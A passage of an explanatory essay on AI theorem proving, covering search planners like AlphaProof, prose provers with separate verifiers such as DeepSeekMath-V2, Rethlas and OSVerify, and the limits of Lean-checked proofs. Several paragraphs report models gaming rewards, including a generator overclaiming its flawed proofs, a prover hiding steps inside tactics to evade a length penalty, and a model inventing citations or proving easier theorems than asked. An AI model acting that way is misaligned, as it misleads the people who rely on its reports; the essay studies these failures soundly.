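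Because of the zero, A scores only 0.35 + 0.6 × √2/3 = 0.63 in round 3, while B, still untried, scores 0.5 + 0.3 × √2 = 0.92. The planner switches to B and finds a goal rated 0.6. In round 4 it continues through B1, where one of the model's three suggestions closes the last goal, so the proof is B, then B1, then that suggestion.

GPT-f's original rule would have given these goals priorities of 0.6 for A, 0.36 for A1, 0.30 for B, 0.18 for A2 and 0.15 for B1, and the planner would have expanded them in that order. The failure at A1 doesn't lower A2's priority, so the planner would have returned to A's branch before trying B1. That wastes only one expansion here, but in a real tree, a branch that can't lead to a proof can contain thousands of goals.

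A planner can also abandon a goal too early. In the example, it treated the goal after A1 as a dead end because three suggestions had failed, but a fourth might have worked.

Lample and colleagues tested this approach with a system that proved 41.0% of a set of olympiad-style problems in Lean, compared with 36.6% for a later version of GPT-f. In a simplified environment for proving equations, it found proofs of 82 and 117 steps for two textbook identities. When they replaced the value function with a constant 0.5, the success rate fell from 78.1% to 65.6% on a set of such identities and from 57.4% to 52.2% on unseen Metamath theorems.

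### Constructions in AlphaGeometry

In Euclidean geometry, a program can do most of the deduction by itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, has a symbolic engine that applies fixed rules about angles, ratios and similar triangles to the known facts until it can derive nothing new. Jiang and colleagues describe the engine as a database of deduction rules combined with algebraic reasoning. If the engine hasn't reached the conclusion, the language model proposes a *construction*, such as an extra point or line, and the engine starts again with the larger diagram. A guess helps here because there are infinitely many points to choose from and no rule for picking one. A useless point wastes some time but cannot lead the engine to a false conclusion.

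Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) gives an example from that year's contest, a problem about a triangle ABC whose inscribed circle has centre I. AlphaGeometry 2, an improved version, proposed a point E on the line BI such that angle AEB is a right angle. E therefore lies on the circle with diameter AB, whose centre is the midpoint of AB. That midpoint was already in the problem but had few connections to anything else. With E added, the engine could find the similar triangles it needed, and the system solved the problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in formal language. AlphaGeometry 2 could solve 83% of the olympiad geometry problems from the previous 25 years, up from 53% for the original.

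Few other parts of mathematics have an engine that can deduce so much on its own. In algebra and number theory, every step is an open choice, and Google DeepMind built a planner for these fields that searches over Lean tactics.

### How AlphaProof works

AlphaProof competed in 2024, and its developers published the full method in *Nature* in November 2025. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning algorithm. It treats a proof as a game in which the moves are tactics and Lean checks whether the player has won.

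A system that learns to prove theorems as if playing a game needs many problems to practice on, and people have written far too few Lean proofs to supply them. Google DeepMind says it fine-tuned its Gemini model to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean. The training set eventually held 80 million formal statements, according to a press release from Nature Asia, presumably because the same problem can be translated in many ways. Many of the translations were wrong, but this did surprisingly little harm, because AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove every statement, and Lean can check a proof or disproof of a mistranslated statement too. Thomas Hubert, one of the project's leaders, says in *DeepMind’s latest*, an Ars Technica article from November 2025, that imperfect problems gave the system good opportunities to learn from mistakes.

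The neural network has a few billion parameters and two outputs, a *policy* and a *value*. The policy suggests tactics for the current proof state, much as GPT-f did, and the value estimates how far that state is from a finished proof. Before any trial and error, the developers trained the network on mathematics and code and then on about 200,000 proofs from Mathlib, according to *AlphaProof Paper*, notes on an account by Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on the system.

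The selection rule is a variant of the one in the worked search. *Reap*, the open planner modelled on AlphaProof, writes it in a form that is equivalent to

$$\text{score}(t)=\gamma^{\,d(t)}+c(N)\,P(t)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(t)},\qquad c(N)=c_{\text{init}}+\log\frac{N+c_{\text{base}}+1}{c_{\text{base}}}$$

where *d*(*t*) is the average estimate of how many more tactics the proof will need after *t*. With γ = 0.99, as in Reap, a tactic that leaves an estimated five steps gets 0.95 for the first term and one that leaves fifty gets 0.61, so the planner prefers short routes. The exploration factor *c*(*N*) is no longer constant. It grows slowly with the number of visits, so a planner that has spent a long time at one state becomes more willing to try tactics it has ignored.

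The policy's existing suggestions may not include the right tactic, so both planners request new ones at states they keep revisiting. With Reap's settings, the planner requests six tactics when it first reaches a state, six more after about 150 visits, and another six after about 470.

When a tactic splits a goal into subgoals, AlphaProof and Reap both pass the value of the hardest subgoal back up the search tree. If one subgoal seems to be three steps from a proof and another ten, the pair counts as ten steps away. Reap's planner also tends to work on the harder subgoal first, which makes sense because proving the easy one achieves nothing if the hard one can't be proved. A drawback of the rule is that it ignores the number of subgoals, so a tactic that leaves five ten-step goals ranks the same as a tactic that leaves one.

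Some goals cannot be separated. To prove that there is a number *x* that is both prime and larger than 100, a prover may postpone choosing *x* and create one goal for each property. Working on these goals independently could produce two different numbers, so Reap keeps goals together while they share an undecided term like *x*.

### Learning from Lean's verdicts

In each cycle of AlphaProof's training, the planner searches for proofs and disproofs with the current network, and Lean checks the results. The planner receives a reward for each statement it settles and a small penalty for each step. Training then makes the tactics in successful proofs more probable and improves the value estimates. The improved network can settle harder statements in the next cycle, and those provide new training data. According to the notes on Schrittwieser's account, the team began with small searches and enlarged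 them gradually, to avoid wasting time on problems that were still too hard. AlphaProof worked through millions of problems this way over several weeks before the contest.

*Reap* shows the effect on a much smaller scale. Its network has 1.7 billion parameters, and the whole process took 60 GPU-days. The system solved 134 of 244 competition-style problems within eight attempts before learning from its own searches, and 191 afterwards.

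For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continued training during the contest. It generated variations of each problem, such as special cases or slightly weaker claims, and tried to prove or disprove them. Lean checked the attempts, and AlphaProof trained on the successful ones until it could prove the original. This took a great deal of computation.

Problems that ask for an answer, such as "find all pairs of numbers for which…", need one more step, because Lean can check a statement only if it already contains an answer. The team had another Gemini model generate hundreds of candidate answers to each of these problems, and the right answer was always among them, according to a passage from the *Nature* paper posted in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum. AlphaProof could then try to disprove the wrong candidates and prove the remaining one.

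### The 2024 olympiad

AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each solution received full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

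The comparison with human medallists is imperfect because the systems worked under different conditions. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others. People also translated the problems into formal language for the systems. A mistranslation was harmless in training, but in the contest it would have led to a proof of the wrong theorem.

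A year after that result, language models reached gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary prose. In May 2026, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Nexus, which, according to Aarhus University, has resolved long-standing open problems.

### The case for planners

Polu and Sutskever compared theorem proving with Go. In both, a program can check whether it has succeeded and can generate unlimited new examples. They concluded that a prover could keep improving by training on its own proofs.

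There is good evidence that a prover improves by learning from its own searches. On Metamath, Lample and colleagues compared a prover that kept learning this way with one whose model stayed fixed, allowing both the same number of attempts. The fixed prover levelled off at 66% of the theorems, while the learning prover passed 74% after a week. The learning prover had practised on those theorems, but training also raised the share of unseen theorems it proved within 32 attempts, from 61.2% to 72.4%. On 160 identities for which the researchers supplied no proofs, the fixed prover never got beyond 36%, while the learning prover reached 91.3%.

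But a correct proof is not necessarily a good training example. When Lample and colleagues trained on every proof the search had found for the goals it solved, the success rate on the identities was 40.6%. It was 78.1% when they trained on only the shortest proofs. Checking proofs with Lean would not by itself have produced that improvement, because both sets contained only correct proofs.

This argument also supports the checker more than the planner, because any method that finds proofs and has them checked produces the same kind of training data, including an agent loop without a search tree.

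The builders also argue that a planner directs computing power to where it is most useful. The value functions in GPT-f and HyperTree Proof Search made a clear difference in the experiments above. Later evidence is weaker. Hou (2026), in *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover*, tried Monte Carlo tree search in a prover designed to run on a laptop, but dropped it because it was much slower than *beam search*. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial proofs and prefers those with the fewest goals left. But Hou's prover handles only small goals, where careful planning helps least.

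*Reap* provides stronger evidence against this view. With 32 attempts per problem, its trained system solved 195 of the 244 problems, and 193 with the value estimates switched off. It still solved 188 with 512 search rounds per attempt instead of 8,192. The planner may have mattered less because training had changed how the model wrote proofs. On problems that the system could solve both before and after learning from its searches, the average proof fell from 21.7 tactics to 5.2, but the typical tactic became more than three times as long and took Lean over three times as long to run. Training had penalised the number of tactics, so the model learned to put more into each one, including intermediate claims and calls to Lean's automatic solvers. Some of the shorter proofs came from better ideas, but in others the model had moved steps inside tactics, where the planner didn't count them.

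## The view that models can check their own proofs

AlphaProof can't start work on a theorem until someone has stated it in Lean, and much current research relies on concepts that nobody has defined in Lean. Supporters of a third view would have models both write proofs in ordinary language and check them.

### The case for prose

Mathlib covers much of an undergraduate mathematics degree and a fair amount of graduate mathematics. But a research paper may depend on many concepts that Mathlib lacks, and someone has to formalise them before Lean can check the argument. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system whose agents write informal proofs and review one another's work. The paper notes that adding AlphaProof would increase confidence in the proofs, but only for results that existing formal libraries can express.

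A prover that works in prose can also draw on a much larger literature. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Matlas, a search engine that covers 8.51 million mathematical statements from published papers and textbooks. Mathlib has about a twentieth as many theorems and definitions.

Translation is also expensive. In September 2026, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. The proof is about 230,000 lines long and took a large swarm of agents to produce (Liu 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). This argument from cost is getting weaker, at least for the richest companies, now that Anthropic has translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

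The argument about readers will probably last longer. Mathematicians learn from prose and use it to discuss half-finished ideas. Zheng and colleagues' system keeps a working paper with margin notes that show where a claim came from and where the reviewing agents got stuck. Lean can't check a sketch until someone has turned it into code.

### The 2025 olympiad

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6 (Willison 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI's model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools, in two 4.5-hour sessions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math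 problems*. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had scored 28 the year before.

Different people marked the two sets of proofs. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, whom Willison quotes, said that three former olympiad medallists independently marked each of its model's proofs, then agreed on the scores. IT-Online reported that the olympiad's own coordinators marked Deep Think's proofs by the criteria they use for students. TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?* reports that Thang Luong of Google DeepMind objected that OpenAI had not used the official marking guidelines. Luong works for a competitor, but his objection was fair, and there is better evidence for Deep Think's score.

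Both results show that a model can write correct olympiad proofs in prose. They are weaker evidence that a model can check such proofs, since people did the marking and OpenAI gave few details of its method. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) cites a better test by Huang and Yang, who put publicly available models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, in a loop that alternated between solving and verifying. The loop solved five of the six problems, far more than the same models solved without it.

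### Training a model to mark proofs

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its whole method in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025). Developers usually train models on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers, but a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning, and many proof problems have no final answer at all. DeepSeek therefore trained a model to grade proofs before training one to write them.

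Mathematicians first marked a sample of model-written proofs of olympiad-style problems. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0. The *verifier* then learned to list a proof's faults and predict its mark. Its reward was one minus the difference between its mark and the mathematicians' mark.

This scheme let a verifier collect the full reward for giving a bad proof the right mark, even if it invented the faults. So the team trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the listed faults were real and justified the mark, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that judgment. The average quality score of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the marks. But the meta-verifier gave those scores, so some of the gain may only reflect what it happens to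 score highly.

The model that wrote the proofs, the *generator*, had a related problem. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim success even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. They changed its reward to

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,m\,(1-|s'-s|)$$

where *s* is the verifier's mark for the proof, *s*′ is the mark the generator gives itself, and *m* is the quality of its self-assessment according to the meta-verifier. (The proof and self-assessment must also follow a set format.) With *m* = 1, the rewards are as follows:

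| Verifier's mark | Generator's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A generator that admits a fatal flaw in its proof receives about a quarter of the full reward, while one that claims the flawed proof is correct receives nothing. By contrast, the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised reward guessing. But this scheme encourages honesty only mildly. If a proof is either perfect or worthless, and *m* stays at 1, the generator maximises its expected reward by giving itself full marks whenever the proof is more likely right than wrong.

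A single favourable self-assessment is therefore weak evidence, so on hard problems DeepSeek used many. The same model wrote and checked the proofs, starting with 64 proofs and checking each one 64 times. The system then selected the 64 proofs with the highest average marks and chose eight check reports for each, favouring reports that described faults. It wrote a revised proof from each pairing of a proof with a report. It repeated this process until a proof passed all 64 checks, or for at most 16 rounds.

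Mathematicians then marked the best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. All three contests had already ended, so this wasn't a live test like the ones in July. On the problems it didn't solve, the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs.

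### Separating the author from the referee

Google DeepMind's Aletheia has a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all built on Gemini Deep Think, which take turns until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a limit. The verifier judges the finished solution separately from the thinking that produced it. Feng and colleagues found that the model could then recognise flaws it had missed while writing.

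Feng and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why a model may miss flaws in its own proof. Training may reward it for guessing or bluffing while it solves a problem, or pages of reasoning in favour of a false conclusion may make it more likely to accept that conclusion. They don't decide between these explanations, but separating checking from solving helped in practice. On 30 olympiad-style problems marked by human experts, Aletheia scored 95.1%, better than Deep Think with the same underlying model at any amount of computation they tried.

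Aletheia also left more than 40% of a set of PhD-level exercises unanswered. The mathematicians who worked with it liked this because it saved them from reading hopeless attempts.

Rethlas, which Ju and colleagues built, applies the same idea to research problems. Its generator keeps notes on examples and failed attempts between rounds and writes a paper-like document of lemmas leading to the theorem. A new instance of the verifier checks each version. It receives the document and the references, but no information about how the generator arrived at them. It lists critical errors and gaps and suggests repairs. Rethlas accepts a proof only when the verifier lists no critical errors and no gaps.

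Liu, who worked on Rethlas, compares this to journal refereeing. Authors believe their own proofs, so journals ask someone with no stake in the result to check them.

The verifier also has to check citations. Feng and colleagues found that Gemini without internet access sometimes invented papers. After training in web search, it mostly cited real papers but could still cite them for theorems they don't contain. Rethlas's verifier looks up each cited result and checks that its terms mean the same thing in the proof as in the source. The generator must quote each result in full, which once caused a problem. A proof about algebraic groups needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. To avoid reproducing the text, Rethlas cited a survey instead, but the survey's version left out the part the proof needed.

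Rethlas produced the otherwise correct proof in 44 minutes. GPT-5.5 Pro, working alone, produced a wrong one. *On some open problems in commutative algebra resolved by Rethlas* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rethlas has also settled several published open problems without human help. Human experts then verified the proofs. In July 2026, Rethlas found a counterexample about matroids, structures that generalise linear independence, in 4 hours and 59 minutes. According to *Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of matroids need not be unimodal* (2026), the same base model failed to solve the problem in two attempts through its web interface.

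Ju and colleagues don't treat the referee's approval as final. They paired Rethlas with Archon, which translates its proofs into Lean, because even experienced mathematicians sometimes misjudge an argument in prose. When the two systems solved an algebra problem that D. D. Anderson posed in 2014, Archon had to fill nontrivial gaps in the written proof and its references.

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single verifier told to check everything at once missed critical faults. The open-source system it describes, also called QED, splits the checking into stages. The first stage checks citations and completeness and compares the problem statement with the original word by word, because models sometimes prove an easier theorem than the one they were given. A second stage goes through the argument line by line. QED solved five of 18 research problems that experts had supplied.

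### A shared graph of checked facts

Rethlas keeps the whole proof in one document. The generator rereads it in every round, and two agents can't safely edit it at once. *Danus* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) replaces the document with a graph. Each node is a *fact*, a statement with a proof that the verifier has accepted, and arrows show which facts depend on which. Three to nine workers look for new facts at the same time, and each loads only the facts it needs.

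The main agent plans the work but can't add facts, and only the verifier can approve them. The software enforces this by limiting which tools each agent can use, which is safer than instructions in a prompt. If a fact turns out to be wrong, the system deletes it along with everything that depends on it. Such deletions were rare and happened mostly because a cited paper contained an error, since the verifier treats published results as correct.

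The graph serves roughly the same purpose for Danus as Mathlib does for Lean, with a learned checker deciding what goes in. One test was a matroid problem that the mathematician Ronnie Cheng had solved but not yet published. GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress. Rethlas ran three times, and its verifier rejected the drafts from every run. Danus proved the main results in about five days. Its graph had 3,157 facts, in chains up to 54 deep, and the main theorem depended on 499 of those facts.

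A paper can be wrong even when the facts behind it are correct, because a model compresses steps and joins facts that don't quite fit together when it turns the graph into prose. Danus therefore sends the finished manuscript back to the verifier.

Pharos, which replaced Danus in September 2026, gives stronger models larger tasks. A worker in Pharos spends an hour or two on a fact, compared with around ten minutes in Danus. The main agent also keeps a *route board*, a record of each strategy's status and what to try next. Using GPT-6 Astra, Pharos found a new algebraic proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known theorem in geometry, in just under 20 hours without human help. Mathematicians had tried GPT-6 Astra Pro on the same problem without success, even after many rounds of guidance. The graph held 273 facts, but only four appear in the final proof, so there are far fewer places where a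 false accept could invalidate the proof than among the 499 facts in the Danus example.

Most of these comparisons come from people who built the systems, and each covers a single problem. The larger system also uses far more computation than the plain model, so the comparisons can't show how much of the improvement came from checking.

### Looking for one error at a time

When a system generates thousands of claims, both the system and the people who have to read its output need a stricter referee. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye et al., 2026) presents OSVerify, which divides refereeing into finding possible errors and confirming them.

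1. A model splits the proof in two, and usually splits each half again.
2. A *proposer* examines the whole proof and each piece, with the full text available throughout, and lists anything that might be wrong.
3. A *validator* takes one suspected error at a time and labels it unreal, minor or substantial. It does this 16 times for each suspected error.
4. The proof's score is the highest share of "substantial" labels that any one error receives. OSVerify rejects the proof if the score reaches a threshold.

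The proposer can flag suspected errors liberally because the validator throws out false alarms. Nie and colleagues expected validating to be easier than proposing, since the validator checks a specific claim and doesn't have to search for errors. They tested this with a fairly weak open model on proofs of research-level problems. They measured the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen bad case a worse score than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is guessing. That chance was 0.68 when the model judged whole proofs and 0.90 when it judged specific suspected errors.

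This partly answers Kambhampati, who doubted that models benefit from checking being easier than solving. They seem to benefit when the question is narrow enough, which fits Bohnet and colleagues' success with checking plans one action at a time. However, the 0.90 applies only to errors the proposer has suggested, so the validator never examines a fatal step that the proposer overlooks.

Nie and colleagues don't want the system to have the last word. They set a low limit on the false-reject rate *r*, so as not to lose rare correct proofs, and make the false-accept rate *a* as small as they can within it. Human experts read whatever passes. In the notation used earlier, the average number of proofs they read for each correct one is

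$$1+\frac{ea}{(1-e)(1-r)}$$

In the earlier example, one proposal in 1,000 is right, *a* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.1. That checker is too unreliable to use alone, but with it, experts would read about 57 proofs for each correct one instead of 1,000. Reading 57 proofs might well be worthwhile for a valuable theorem, and halving *a* would reduce the number to about 29.

### Shared blind spots

The main worry about all these designs is that the prover and the verifier are often the same model. A model that writes a false step has given it a high probability, and another copy may well rate the step as just as plausible. The verifier then receives the errors it is least likely to detect. An and colleagues found this problem in early versions of QED. The prover and verifier were separate calls to the same model, so the verifier had no access to the prover's reasoning, but it still often missed subtle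 flaws.

Repeated checking helps catch errors that a model sometimes misses, but not errors it never recognises. If each check has a one in ten chance of catching a certain error, all 64 of DeepSeek's checks will miss it only about once in 850 times. Nie and colleagues saw something similar when they had a model judge whole proofs and vote. The share of bad proofs it rejected rose with the number of votes and then levelled off.

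Training could make the verifier's blind spots worse. DeepSeek's generator is rewarded according to the verifier's marks, so training rewards any kind of error the verifier misses along with correct work. Retraining the verifier on harder proofs should help, but in the last two rounds models marked those proofs too. Shao and colleagues found that these automatic marks agreed well with expert judgment, which is somewhat reassuring.

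One remedy is to use different models. QED can run Claude, Codex and Gemini side by side, both to write proofs and to check them. The gain depends on how often the models make the same errors, and Iyengar's results with eight judges suggest that they often do.

Another remedy is to change how the model checks. Liu describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong. OSVerify, running the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error that affected three places and suggested fixes. In a separate test with stronger models, it found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions held up after revision. At least some blind spots therefore come from asking a model to judge a whole proof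 at once, and a better procedure can remove those without a better model.

QED's own results also suggest that using the same model to write and check proofs isn't always a problem. In one set of runs, GPT-5.5 did both under the stricter two-stage procedure, and the experts agreed with the verifier about every proof it accepted.

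## The view that a machine-checked proof settles less than it seems

Critics of machine-checked proofs begin by pointing out that Lean's kernel can't compare the problem statement in a proof with the original wording, which is one of the first things QED's verifier does. They also object that a certificate gives mathematicians little of the understanding they want from a proof, even if the formal statement is right.

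### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Kevin Buzzard runs Xena, a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, so he is no enemy of the software. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) he explains why people still need to ask what a Lean file proves. His first example looks much like this:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. It resembles Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean compiles it anyway because it is still meaningful, so the author has to notice that a, b and c must be positive.

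This slip would do little harm to anyone trying to prove the theorem, since no proof of a false statement would compile. But a system looking for counterexamples might wrongly report that it had refuted the theorem. A slip that weakens the statement is more dangerous. If someone had mistakenly added the condition that n is a multiple of 4, Lean would accept a proof of only that case, which Fermat himself settled in the 17th century.

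### Statements that need thousands of lines

A mathematician who knows Lean would spot the zero quickly, and defenders of formal proof rely on this. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes an ideal in which a person checks the short, readable part of an argument and software checks the long, mechanical part. Fermat's Last Theorem fits this well, because its statement takes two lines and an Anthropic proof of it takes 13 million. The statement is so short because Mathlib already defines natural numbers and powers. Human experts have checked Mathlib's definitions carefully.

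The defence is weaker where Mathlib lacks the definitions. Buzzard describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, that someone submitted to Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures. The statement alone depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

Buzzard's other example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The list has several infinite families and 26 exceptions called *sporadic groups*. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification in 2026. The file with the statement draws on over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. About 5,600 of those lines determine what the statement means, including definitions of sporadic groups that Mathlib mostly lacks. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

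Reading 5,600 lines is a big job, but experts could do it, whereas they couldn't read the whole proof. In the meantime, Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This argument has some force because the theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If the code defined some other group in place of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and no proof would compile.

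But the argument works only for definitions that are too narrow. A definition that admits extra groups would make the theorem easier to prove. If every simple group satisfied the code's definition of "sporadic", the theorem would be trivial.

Tests can catch many mistakes of this kind. The smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, so Lean should be able to prove that the group defined in the code has that many. Proving a few known facts about each group wouldn't show that the definitions are right, but a wrong definition would have to pass every test to go unnoticed.

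### Lean files without the main theorem

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers at once, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Buzzard, the code for about 38 of these, or 13%, doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960, in every dimension. But the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls impressive in its own right. theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on the social network Mathstodon, believes that OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same problem.

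OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete. A reader would be mistaken to take "comes with Lean code" to mean "checked in Lean".

A Lean expert can usually find such a gap by comparing two statements, but someone has to make the comparison. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In mid-November, Buzzard wrote that people still hadn't made these comparisons systematically, though he had no reason to expect them to reveal mismatches.

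### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, meaning that an initially smooth flow can stop being smooth in finite time. Cook (2026) notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that OpenAI released a Lean proof along with the prose one. The Lean code proves blow-up for a fluid with an outside force acting on it, and Hales includes this result in his list of formalized theorems.

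Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean proof follows a different argument from the prose proof in places, so it can't establish that the prose proof is correct. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they don't claim that the prose proof is wrong.

*Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, distinguishes translating a statement from translating a proof. If the statement is translated faithfully, a proof that Lean accepts establishes the theorem, even if the original proof was translated badly. Bastounis and colleagues give an example using the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra Ultra a wrong proof, which factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x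 + 1), and returned a valid proof of the theorem, even though the argument they had submitted was wrong.

They trace this to the usual agent loop. Lean checks only that the code proves the theorem, so the model can repair or replace the original argument, and must do so if that argument is wrong.

They found two clear mismatches between the prose and the Lean proofs in OpenAI's paper. One is in a lemma about the equation Nφ = F, where F is a known smooth function, N takes a derivative in a fixed direction, and φ is the solution. The prose bounds the first *m* derivatives of φ using *m* + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem uses *m* + 5. Both proofs break F into waves. Solving for φ can enlarge each wave by a factor proportional to its frequency |*k*|, so with four extra derivatives the terms shrink like 1/|*k*|³, and their sum is finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof sums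 terms that shrink like 1/|*k*|⁴, which requires a fifth extra derivative.

The other mismatch is in an argument that two solutions must be the same. The prose proof bounds an integral involving pressure by the size of the difference between the two flows, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies. The prose proof cites a published theorem about certain operators to get its bound. The Lean proof uses a different argument that needs only an easier fact about those operators.

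Neither mismatch is evidence of an error in the prose. Since F is smooth, it has a fifth derivative, and the weaker bound is evidently enough for the Lean proof. But a mathematician who cites the four-derivative bound in another paper would be relying on prose that neither Lean theorem supports. That risk is realistic, given the mistakes OSVerify found in OpenAI preprints. Bastounis and colleagues are right that the prose still needs referees.

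Translators can do better when they try to preserve the argument. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, gives the example of the Liquid Tensor Experiment, which Peter Scholze proposed in December 2020 to find out whether one of his own proofs was correct. A team led by Johan Commelin finished it in Lean in July 2022. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) introduces PISTIS, a system that formalizes a prose proof segment by segment. A faithful translation should show where the prose has a gap instead of silently filling it. So far the demonstration covers only Euclidean geometry, where arguments are much shorter than OpenAI's.

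### What the impossibility theorem shows

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate faithfully in every case. They imagine a textbook passage about a polynomial p(n, x₁, …, x_k) with whole-number coefficients. The textbook's author defines N as the smallest n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and notes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the passage makes sense only if N exists, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate it otherwise.

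Lean may not catch the problem. If p = x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 solve the equation for every n, so there is no N. But Mathlib's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses it gives N = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the algebra. A test of known consequences would expose the error, because N = 0 should mean that x₁ + x₂ = 0 has no solution, but x₁ = x₂ = 0 is a solution.

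Bastounis and colleagues use a theorem from work on Hilbert's tenth problem to show that no program can always tell whether N exists. For any computer program, there is a polynomial p for which p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has a solution exactly when the program stops on input n. N then exists exactly when the program runs for ever on at least one input. Turing proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a program stops on a given input. Deciding whether it stops on all inputs is harder, and would be impossible even for a machine that could solve Turing's problem. Bastounis and colleagues call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem" because more complicated definitions of N make the question harder without limit.

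The theorem rules out a translator that handles every possible passage, always gives an answer and never makes a mistake. It allows one that sometimes returns "unknown", and it doesn't estimate how often translators fail on the passages mathematicians write. Proof search can't be automated in full generality either, but AI still finds proofs. A translator can also often avoid the difficulty by stating the hidden assumption explicitly ("suppose N is the smallest such n") and leaving someone to prove it.

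Meta's attempt to translate textbooks is better evidence that translation is a problem in practice. As Bastounis and colleagues recount, Meta announced in spring 2026 that it had put 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Members of the Lean community then read some of the code. Meta had reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy couldn't find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent thought the algebraic geometry code proved only what was already in Mathlib. These are forum comments on a small part of the project, but Meta's faithfulness checks, done mainly with other AI models, had evidently passed a lot of bad translations.

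### Proofs that nobody understands

Even if the statement is faithful and Lean accepts the proof, many mathematicians would still feel that something was missing. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process in which they read it, criticise it, generalise it and use it. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) renew the argument in *The Industrialization of Noise*, which calls OpenAI's October release "industrial pollution". They argue that human attention is limited and that a flood of unread papers makes the good ones harder to find.

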